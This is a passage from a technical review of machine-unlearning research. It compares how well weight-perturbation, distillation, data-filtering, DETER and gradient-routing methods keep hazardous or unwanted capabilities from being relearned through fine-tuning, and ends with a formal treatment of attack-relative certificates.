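The second measurement was linear connectivity to the original model. The researchers mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and recorded the accuracy of each mixture. They found no barrier between the original model and the SCRUB model, but a high one between the original and the model retrained from scratch, even though those two started from the same random weights. The two methods with a weight penalty also produced barriers. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*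 (2026) applies connectivity to unlearned models more generally.

Both measurements separated the vulnerable methods from the resistant ones, but distance was the more reliable predictor. The evidence came from methods that deliberately increased one or the other.

### Moving the model on purpose

The simplest of the three new methods, Weight Distortion, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then repairs the model by fine-tuning it on the retain set. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights a distance of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 66$.

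Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly. In simplified form, with $L_r$ the loss on the retain set and $\beta$ the size of the reward, it minimises

$$L_r(\theta) - \beta \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert .$$

The third method, Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning or CBFT, tries to raise a barrier. It minimises

$$L_r(\theta) - 0.001\, L_{r+f}\!\left(\frac{\theta + \theta_0}{2}\right),$$

where $L_{r+f}$ is the loss on retained and forgotten images together. The second term makes the network perform badly halfway between its current and original weights. Training ignores that term once the midpoint loss exceeds 50, since otherwise the network could keep improving its score by making the midpoint ever worse.

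On CIFAR-10 the first two methods resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, and CBFT did clearly worse. CBFT raised a larger barrier than the other methods, but its weights stayed relatively close to the original's. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect it did worse because it acts on the model's outputs, which influences the weights only indirectly. A network can satisfy the barrier term with a fairly small change, as long as the loss is high at the midpoint between the original and new weights. Relearning also doesn't have to follow the straight line between them, so it may avoid the barrier.

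CBFT did, however, show considerable resistance on CIFAR-100. Applying it as a second stage on CIFAR-10 also made SCRUB and Circuit Breakers models much harder to reverse. The evidence for ranking distance above barriers therefore comes mainly from one dataset and one way of building a barrier.

The table compares Weight Distortion with the older method of fine-tuning under a weight penalty, for different amounts of unlearning on CIFAR-10. Relearning here used only the retain set.

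| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Test images after unlearning | Test images after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | 1 | 100% | 99.99% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Weight penalty | 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| Weight penalty | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 88.2% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 84.5% | 90.1% |
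| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 86.0% | 89.6% |

Even the best result, 58.6%, is above the retrained model's level of just under 50%, so some trace of the forgotten images probably remained. Weight Distortion also lowered accuracy on new images, shown in the fifth column. One epoch with the weight penalty hardly changed the model, so its 93.8% accuracy approximates the original's. Weight Distortion reduced this to 86%, more than doubling the error rate from about 6% to 14%. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, across all their methods, those that defended best had the lowest test accuracy.

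With 100 epochs of training, the older method comes close to Weight Distortion. After relearning, it was about 7 points worse on the forget set but 3 points better on test images. However, those 100 epochs took about two and a half hours, and training the original model had taken about three, so a developer might as well retrain from scratch. Weight Distortion's main advantage is speed, because one epoch of repair after adding noise gave nearly the same resistance as a hundred.

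The results carried over only partly to other settings. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, accuracy on the forget set after relearning was 63.5% for the retrained model and 93.4% for SCRUB. Weight Distortion reached 78.9% and Weight Dist Reg 73.9%, both better than SCRUB but at least ten points above the retrained model. On ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable when the researchers reused its old settings. A developer would therefore have to retune the method for each model and run relearning tests to check whether the tuning had worked.

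### Choosing where the weights move

The distance the weights move measures how much a model has changed, but not what the change affected. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this objection for language models and argues that a robust removal should concentrate its changes on weights that matter for the forget set and avoid weights that matter for the retain set. The paper uses this rule to build FRAG, a score for predicting resistance to an attack without running it, and FRP, a removal method. It also doesn't count a model as robust if the model has lost its general usefulness, which is a fair standard for any method that works by disturbing weights.

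Three other groups have tried to make removal last by controlling how the model changes, each with a different idea of which changes are hard to undo.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, looked at the landscape immediately around the unlearned model. If the forget objective $\ell_f$ is low when the model performs badly on the forget set, an attacker wants a small change $\delta$ to the weights that makes it high. Sharpness-aware unlearning prepares for the worst such change within a radius $\rho$:

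$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} \; \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta).$$

Solving the inner problem exactly would require too much computation, so the method takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises $\ell_f$ fastest. To a first approximation, this replaces $\ell_f(\theta)$ with $\ell_f(\theta) + \rho \lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert$. The extra term penalises a steep slope, so training settles where a small step in any direction gains the attacker little.

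The removal method NPO and a sharpness-aware version of it both lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP to 26%. Relearning on 20 forget-set samples for one epoch raised accuracy to 43% for plain NPO and 30% for the sharpness-aware version. Three epochs on the same samples raised it to 63% and 41%. One epoch on 60 samples raised it to 63% and 55%, so the sharpness-aware version's advantage shrank as the attacker's data grew. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell from 44% to 42%.

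Fan and colleagues set the protected radius $\rho$ to only 0.01, because 0.001 helped little and 0.1 interfered with the removal. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, moves each weight by roughly the step size in its first update. At a step size of one millionth, the first update moves a model with 7 billion weights by about $10^{-6} \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 0.08$, eight times the radius. Any lasting protection must therefore come from flatness that extends well beyond the region the method optimises.

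The added protection from the sharpness-aware version of NPO may not extend far beyond small attacks. In the comparison of ten defences by Rosati and colleagues, recovery took 43 updates against the sharpness-aware version at its fastest step size and 40 against plain NPO. This is compatible with the result from Fan and colleagues, who measured how much accuracy a small, fixed attack restored rather than how many updates recovery took.

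Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at internal activations instead. When a language model reads the forget set, its activations vary mostly along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along many others, the minor components. They found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes activations along the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Changes along the minor components were much more likely to survive relearning.

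Their theory treats the network as approximately linear in its weights during fine-tuning. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$ and $T$ is the number of relearning updates, the fraction of the change that relearning reverses is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. For example, when relearning has undone 90% of the change along one component, it has undone only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Dominant components recover first because they are common to many texts, so almost any similar text pushes them back. The formula on its own predicts a delay, since every fraction approaches one if training continues. Xiao and colleagues add a separate argument that updates along minor components tend to cancel out across examples, so that an attacker couldn't reliably rebuild them even with unlimited training.

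Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation and the leading components before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts along the minor components. They tested it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of some layers toward right angles with their original values, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each weight update. They then attacked the models using Deeb and Roger's test, which measures recovery on questions left out of the retraining.

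| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | Computer security, after removal | After retraining | Biology, after removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The last row is a strong result, since guessing would give about 25% and the model's MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to about 64.6%. But most of the result comes from CIR, and MCU alone improved little on the basic method. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that adding MCU to CIR cut the rise in accuracy on computer security from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that reduction comes from a higher starting accuracy, 25.9% instead of 20.2%, and half from a lower final accuracy.

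A control experiment supports the explanation. Subtracting the same number of middle-ranked or random components gave final accuracies of 36.9% and 37.6% on computer security, no real improvement on CIR alone. The result also depends on how many components are removed. On biology, removing two instead of eight left final accuracy at 36.7%, worse than not using MCU at all. Sharpness-aware unlearning gave inconsistent benefits. The attack covers a specified form of retraining, and the paper doesn't report the smallest number of updates an attacker would need across different step sizes.

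Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, aimed at slow relearning directly. They define the delay as the total excess error during relearning,

$$\text{delay} = \int_0^\infty \big[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi(\theta^*)\big]\,dt,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after relearning for time $t$, $\theta^*$ are the weights that relearning eventually reaches, and $\Phi$ is the error on the forget set. A model that stays inaccurate for longer has a larger delay. Unlike a relearning time, this measure doesn't depend on a chosen accuracy threshold.

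For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that the delay is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\big(L(\theta_u) - L(\theta^*)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the forget set and the fraction, called the condition number, is the steepest curvature at the unlearned weights divided by the gentlest. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is large, because a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress along the gentle ones. But the result is an upper limit. Raising it permits a longer delay without guaranteeing one. It also requires convexity, and neural networks don't have convex losses. In a convex landscape, the loss on a straight line between two perfect solutions can't rise, while the two-neuron network had a barrier of 6.25.

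The method resembles Weight Distortion with the noise spread over many steps. At each step it shrinks the weights slightly, mixes in fresh random ones, trains on the retain set and can also apply reversed training to the forget set. On TinyImageNet, with a random 30% of the images as the forget set, the version with noise ended at 50.8% accuracy on those images. This was close to the retrained model's 47.0%, while SCRUB ended at 64.2%. The version with noise reached 88.1% on the retain set, compared with 93.0% for the retrained model. Under gradient descent, the versions with noise consistently had long delays, and the ranking of methods mostly stayed the same when the step size changed.

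The ranking changed when the researchers tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can't be trained with gradient descent alone, and used Adam for relearning. Adding noise to an existing removal method improved control of the output, lowering the measured share of nude images from 0.413 to 0.224. But the delay fell from 538 to 524, and to 517 when they also added reversed training. A second base method gave the same pattern. The decreases are only a few per cent, but the method is meant to lengthen the delay, and an attacker can use Adam. Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to the optimiser's dynamics.

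### Whether distance itself gives the resistance

These experiments show that some removals last longer than others and that methods that disturb the weights more tend to do better. They don't establish that distance is the cause. Siddiqui and colleagues compared methods that differ in many ways at once, and the methods that moved the weights furthest also reduced test accuracy the most.

Partial retraining could explain the pattern equally well. In ResNet-18, most of the weights are in layers where each neuron has 4,608 incoming weights. A common rule for random initialization gives these weights a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/4608} \approx 0.021$, about the same as the noise in Weight Distortion. Adding that noise partly reinitializes the network, and the repair then trains it on retained data only. The result should therefore resemble a model retrained from scratch and also be far from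 the original weights.

The two-neuron network shows that distance can overstate or understate how hard a capability is to relearn. Setting $a_2 = 0$ moved the network 3 from the original, and relearning took seven updates. If we also rescale the first neuron by 100, the outputs stay the same and the distance grows to 99, but relearning still takes seven updates because the first neuron plays no part in it. If we instead shrink $w_2$ from $-1$ to $-0.01$, the distance is only 3.16, but relearning takes 25 updates. Reordering neurons can also create a large distance between identical functions, and Rosati and colleagues changed the speed of relearning in a real language model by rescaling alone. Ordinary unlearning doesn't make such contrived changes, so distance may still be a useful rough guide when nobody is trying to inflate it. But a developer who rewards distance during training is trying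 to inflate it, and has to check that the extra distance makes relearning slower.

Optimisation theory does give distance a role, but it concerns a different distance. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues start from standard results about how many updates are enough to reach a solution. For a convex loss whose curvature never exceeds $L$, the best general-purpose method that uses only slopes is sure to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss once the number of updates $k$ satisfies

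$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L}{\epsilon}}\;\lVert \theta_u - \theta_* \rVert - 1,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the solution that the attacker reaches. Doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of updates that the theory can promise will suffice, though a particular attack may still need far fewer.

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance to the original model, whereas this formula uses the distance to the attacker's solution. The attacker doesn't have to return to the original weights, so removal can move a model far from those weights and still leave it close to a solution.

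Rosati and colleagues doubt that developers can make the forward distance large in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Pretraining already leaves such a model close to good solutions for many tasks, which is why fine-tuning takes little compute. They say earlier attempts to increase the distance by reversed training have been ineffective, so they turn to curvature instead. If they are right, a developer who wants more distance has to give up some of the general ability that makes the model worth releasing.

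The choice of atypical images may also have made the task easier than removing a capability. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026), Chang and Khanna study when reversed training moves a model away from its original solution. For a simple two-layer image network, they prove that forgetting is easier when the network had to memorise noisy details, because updates for different examples then have less in common. When examples depend on strong shared patterns, forgetting one disturbs many others. A capability such as answering biology questions probably depends on patterns shared with retained skills, so removing it is closer to this harder case.

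Advocates of the view can reasonably reply that reversed training raises the loss on the forget set and moves the weights only as a side effect, so its failure is no evidence against methods that move them deliberately. Rosati and colleagues tested ten defences, but neither Weight Distortion nor Weight Dist Reg was among them. Evidence from language models also gives the view some support. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces REPO, a method that changed the weights much more than NPO or DPO (a common way of training a model to prefer some answers to others), with the largest changes in the middle and final layers. REPO also resisted relearning significantly better than either. This is again a correlation across a few methods, but it shows that substantial movement is possible in a language model.

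Advocates could add that a removal only needs to match a model retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, Weight Distortion came within about ten points of that standard after one epoch of repair.

But that epoch was a full pass over the retain set. Repeating it for a language model would mean training on nearly all of its pretraining data again, and developers use unlearning largely to avoid that expense. The method would have to work with a much smaller repair set, which could leave more of the noise damage in place or make the removal less thorough. Siddiqui and colleagues tested only image classifiers with up to about 21 million weights, so their results don't show how large either effect would be in a language model.

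## The view that a capability must be kept out while the model is built

If permanently removing a capability takes nearly as much work as retraining the model, a developer might do better to keep it out from the start. People who hold this view think pretraining builds structure throughout the network and later edits leave most of it in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model (the product of pretraining) has it. If so, a developer who wants a model to permanently lack a capability would have to keep that structure from forming or train a new network without it.

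The view concerns the weights an attacker starts from. Two models can fail a test equally badly even though one could pass it after only a few training updates.

### Equal outputs from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this claim by producing models with almost the same outputs from different starting weights. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the capability to remove. For the retrained-from-scratch model, they trained another model on the English text alone. They call a model that never sees the unwanted material an oracle.

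The oracle then served as the teacher in distillation, a kind of training in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. For a text $x$, the student minimises

$$\sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token $y$. The sum is zero only when the two agree completely. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the oracle on English and Korean text until the average of this sum was close to zero.

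The student that started from the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly, judging by its outputs. The researchers then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 updates, at several step sizes, and compared each model's fastest recovery. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. A second experiment, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

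All three models had the same architecture and relearning data, so the gap must come from their weights. A near-zero average still allows small differences in output that might carry traces of Korean, but both students matched the oracle closely and only one relearned quickly. An unlearning method can therefore match the outputs of a model retrained from scratch, which is the usual goal, and still leave the capability easy to relearn.

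A developer who had an oracle could simply release it, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed the capability with GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt, then distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized network. MaxEnt trains a model to give every possible next token equal probability on forget-set text. The students relearned the capability much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

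This is probably because the student is trained on the teacher's outputs and doesn't receive its weights. The teacher still contains structure for Korean, but little of it shows in its suppressed answers, and nothing in the distillation makes the student rebuild it. How well the method works therefore depends on how well the teacher's capability is suppressed. After MaxEnt, the arithmetic teacher scored 1.3% on the removed operations and 80% on the retained ones. After RMU, it scored 6.8% and 62%, and its student gained less resistance.

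Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student partway between the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and a random network $N$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N .$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. The method, UNDO, then distils the unlearned model into this damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on retained material. UNDO resembles Weight Distortion, except that it repairs the damaged copy by training it to imitate the unlearned model instead of training it on retained data alone.

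For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the computing used for repair, and $\alpha = 0.2$ already helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. The value of $\beta$ mattered much less, and shrinking the old weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

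The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a public model trained by other developers. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and computer-security material, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, which Lee and colleagues suspect was too little.

### Leaving the material out

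The simplest way to keep a capability out is to delete the relevant text before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology, pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They used another language model to compile a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 biology documents in the WMDP collection. Their strong filter discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised and instructional text.

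The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some, so it removed 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, so a moderate score may reflect test-taking tricks more than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the choices together.

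They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of biology text related to the test, over about 10,000 updates. For comparison, they applied Circuit Breakers to the unfiltered model, with and without extra training against simulated attacks. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as these edited models.

A milder attack, fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text, is more informative about the starting weights. It quickly restored the hazardous knowledge in the Circuit Breakers models but added none to the filtered models. This suggests that the edited weights were still so close to the old ones that almost any training would take them back. The filtered models had no earlier state with that knowledge to return to.

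The longest attacks, at ten thousand updates, took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred updates can probably run thousands. They think good data may be the real obstacle, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. The number of updates needed also depends heavily on the attack. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, the filtered model withstood only 126 updates when the fine-tuning used other questions from the same test.

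Filtering out whole documents is crude because the documents that remain can still teach the unwanted capability. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens from otherwise acceptable documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

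The gap in relearning was much smaller. To match the unfiltered model on medical articles, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. These ratios have different baselines, so the comparison is inexact, but they suggest that a model with very little medical knowledge can still learn medicine fast because it already has the language and general science that medical texts rely on.

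### Training against the capability during pretraining

Filtering doesn't specify what the model should do when it meets the removed material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added an explicit push against it. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the top ones until these made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary updates on the remaining text, the model took one step of reversed training on the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, this step is

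$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{med}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{med}}$ is the loss on those documents, $\eta$ is the current step size and $c$ is the strength of the push.

They measured resistance by fine-tuning on medical research articles from PubMed. The last column of the table gives the number of fine-tuning tokens each model needed to predict such articles as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. The other columns show how much higher each model's loss was than the unfiltered model's before that fine-tuning. All models in the table have 1.03 billion weights.

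| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

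DETER needed just over 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. Its advantage grew with model size. In models with 113 million weights, it needed 0.39 million tokens, compared with 0.13 million for filtering. General knowledge declined only slightly, and filtering accounted for 0.44 of the 0.59 damage to biology.

The model treated with RMU did worse on medical questions than the DETER model, yet it needed only about a fourteenth as many tokens to recover. Evidently, poor performance at release does not reliably predict how long relearning will take. The same was true of a variant of DETER. Optimisers keep running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary and reversed training. When they used one set of averages for both in a model with 224 million weights, the rise in medical loss tripled, from 8.11 to 25.23. But nearly all the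 extra loss vanished within the first few updates of fine-tuning, and the model was easier to restore than the one with separate averages.

These results don't fit the version of the view in which a capability must be kept out from the first update. If that were right, reversed training should work best when it starts immediately. In models with 521 million weights, starting immediately gave 13.5 times the resistance of filtering alone, while starting 60% of the way through pretraining gave 16 times, though the late start did more damage to performance on biology. The data were filtered throughout in both cases, so the models were never trained on the medical documents in the ordinary way.

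DETER also shows that a model can be slow to relearn information it hasn't lost. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the model hasn't lost the medical documents, because reversed training on them helped shape its weights, yet it relearns them more slowly than a model that never saw them learns them. Some starting points without the capability are evidently harder to learn from than others, and a model retrained from scratch isn't the hardest.

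The protection is small in absolute terms. Every method failed within the attacks tested, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest DETER model. On medical questions, the token-filtered model matched the DETER model by the end of a longer attack. Each model also comes from a single pretraining run.

Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens here, whereas the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood 305 million. The models and filters differ, but the way failure was measured probably matters too. A model can get better at predicting PubMed articles by learning how researchers write, but it needs to know particular facts to answer questions about them.

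### Giving the capability its own weights

Filtering works only on material that the developer has found and labelled. Developers can instead train on everything but direct the updates from unwanted material to a reserved part of the network, which they delete before release. *Gradient Routing* (2024) applied this to virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights, directing the updates for 20 virology-related tokens to 80 reserved units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units made the model worse at predicting virology text, even when the test excluded the 20 tokens.

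Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and aimed to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which relate positions in the text to one another, and 64 of 4,096 other units. Each text's label determines which weights take part in training on it.

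| Training text | Weights that compute the output | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as other topics | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first rule collects knowledge of biology in the reserved weights, and the second trains the rest of the network to work without those weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

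Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. SGTM took 350 updates, or 92 million biology tokens. A model that had never trained on articles labelled as biology took 325 updates, and one that had also missed medicine, chemistry and environmental science took 350. RMU took only 50. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5–6%, and the model ended slightly worse than the filtered ones on general text. When they compared it with filtered models that were equally weak on general text, the later part of its relearning looked like that of the more lightly filtered one, so SGTM roughly equals filtering in resisting relearning.

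The approach has a clearer advantage when labels are missing. In a smaller test, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled while training a bilingual model, then removed the weights reserved for Spanish. A filter would have let all 144 million unlabelled tokens through, but the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. This is because once the labelled text has made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too.

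*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds a small separate module for each restricted field instead of reserving existing weights. GRAM can produce versions of a model with different capabilities from one training run. The paper reports results as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training that would have given the same loss. On a collection of children's stories with certain topics removed, brief fine-tuning raised the ratio on those topics from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 for MaxEnt, which is applied after training.

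GRAM's results were close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The tests retained virology and removed other fields, including cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They used only about half a million tokens per field for fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. When only half the training data was labeled, GRAM's ratio on the removed fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

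GRAM didn't isolate the main network completely. In the experiments on real scientific text, half of the batches from a restricted field also updated the shared weights. The main network had trained on the restricted material, but after the deletion it relearned the capability about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Exposure to the data seems to matter less than whether the remaining weights come to support the capability without the deleted part. Ordinary training doesn't confine a capability to one part of the model, so there is no part that can be deleted to remove it cleanly.

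### What it can't prevent

Keeping a capability out doesn't stop someone from teaching it later, as retraining a copy of the two-neuron network showed. For language models, the protection is limited by how fast a capable model can learn a new subject, and studies disagree about how this changes with size. Roland and colleagues found that a fixed amount of fine-tuning restored less of the gap in larger models, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up.

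A model may also infer removed knowledge from what it is allowed to learn. Some text improves a capability without containing any of the facts it depends on, and Rosati and colleagues note that safe data can support a harmful task. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to strengthen filtering by training models on deliberately false biology documents, which often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit hints in the questions, so the higher scores may not mean more knowledge. Roland and colleagues say that where a harmful capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

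The user can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the passages, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model, which limits how much supplying it to one helps an attacker.

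Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping out precise knowledge than general behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing such text than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no specific knowledge and can emerge from almost any text.

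The practical objection to most of these methods is that they can't be used on an existing model, because the developer has to decide what to exclude before pretraining begins. Filtering also needs a separate training run for each combination of capabilities, although GRAM can cover many combinations in one run. Distillation after unlearning starts from a finished model, but its most resistant form takes most of the compute needed to train a new one. Developers who already distil large models into smaller ones could add the unlearning step with little extra compute.

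None of this work proves that a capability will stay out of a model. The researchers chose the attacks and measured how long each model resisted them. Even those measurements depend on how the weights are represented, since Rosati and colleagues found that rescaling the weights can erase the filtered model's measured advantage.

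## The view that only the cost of a stated attack can be guaranteed

If rescaling can erase a filtered model's measured advantage, the measurement depended partly on how the model happened to store its function. People who hold the fourth view think this is a problem for every claim of lasting removal. They accept that some removals last longer than others, but they doubt that anyone can say how long one will last without specifying what the attacker does. They think a developer should promise that a removal will withstand a certain number of training updates under stated conditions, rather than promise that it is permanent.

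Rosati and colleagues make the main argument in their October 2026 paper on information removal. They prove that relearning a capability need not be slow, even after a developer has removed all the information about it.

### What a guarantee has to cover

The relearning time $\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A})$ describes a single attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$, which starts from the released weights $\theta$ and succeeds when the expected loss falls to $\epsilon$. The expectation averages over the attack's own randomness, such as the order of the examples. An attacker with several protocols to choose from will pick the fastest, so for a family $\mathfrak{A}$ of attacks the time that matters is

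$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}).$$

A certificate starts from some property $\gamma(\theta)$ of the released model, such as the amount of information left in it. It converts that property into a number of updates $B$ for which

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta)$$

holds for every model in the stated class. A model that starts above the loss threshold always needs at least one update, so a certificate is informative only if $B$ is greater than one. Rosati and colleagues call it attack-relative if the family contains a single protocol and robust if it contains more. Because training is random, the developer must also state whether the bound holds for every model that training could produce, on average, or with some probability.

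Relearning experiments don't provide this guarantee, because a successful attack only puts an upper limit on the relearning time, and a failed one shows only that one protocol was not enough. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests and think other attacks would probably extract more from their filtered models. Small choices in the attack's setup can decide whether it succeeds. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, an attack recovered almost nothing at a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁶ but worked at larger ones, and fine-tuning on forget and retain data together was the strongest of the data mixtures.

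Xiao and colleagues come closer to a result about a stated attack. Their formula for how fast relearning reverses a change implies that a component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many updates to restore. The formula assumes a constant step size, relearning data that resemble the forget set, and a network that behaves almost linearly during the attack. It estimates the time one kind of attack takes but doesn't prove a minimum time.

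### How a symmetry changes the speed of training

Gradient descent depends on the weights, so two models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. For symmetries that multiply the weights by a matrix, this difference follows from the chain rule.

Let $A$ be an invertible matrix with $L(A\theta) = L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives $A^{\top}\nabla L(A\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)$, and therefore

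$$\nabla L(A\theta) = A^{-\top}\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Now start gradient descent from the transformed weights $\theta'_0 = A\theta_0$, with updates $\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta'_t)$. To follow this run in the original coordinates, write $\theta'_t = A\theta_t$, substitute, and multiply by $A^{-1}$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Training the transformed model is thus the same as training the original with its gradient multiplied by $P = A^{-1}A^{-\top}$. For plain gradient descent, this holds exactly at every update.

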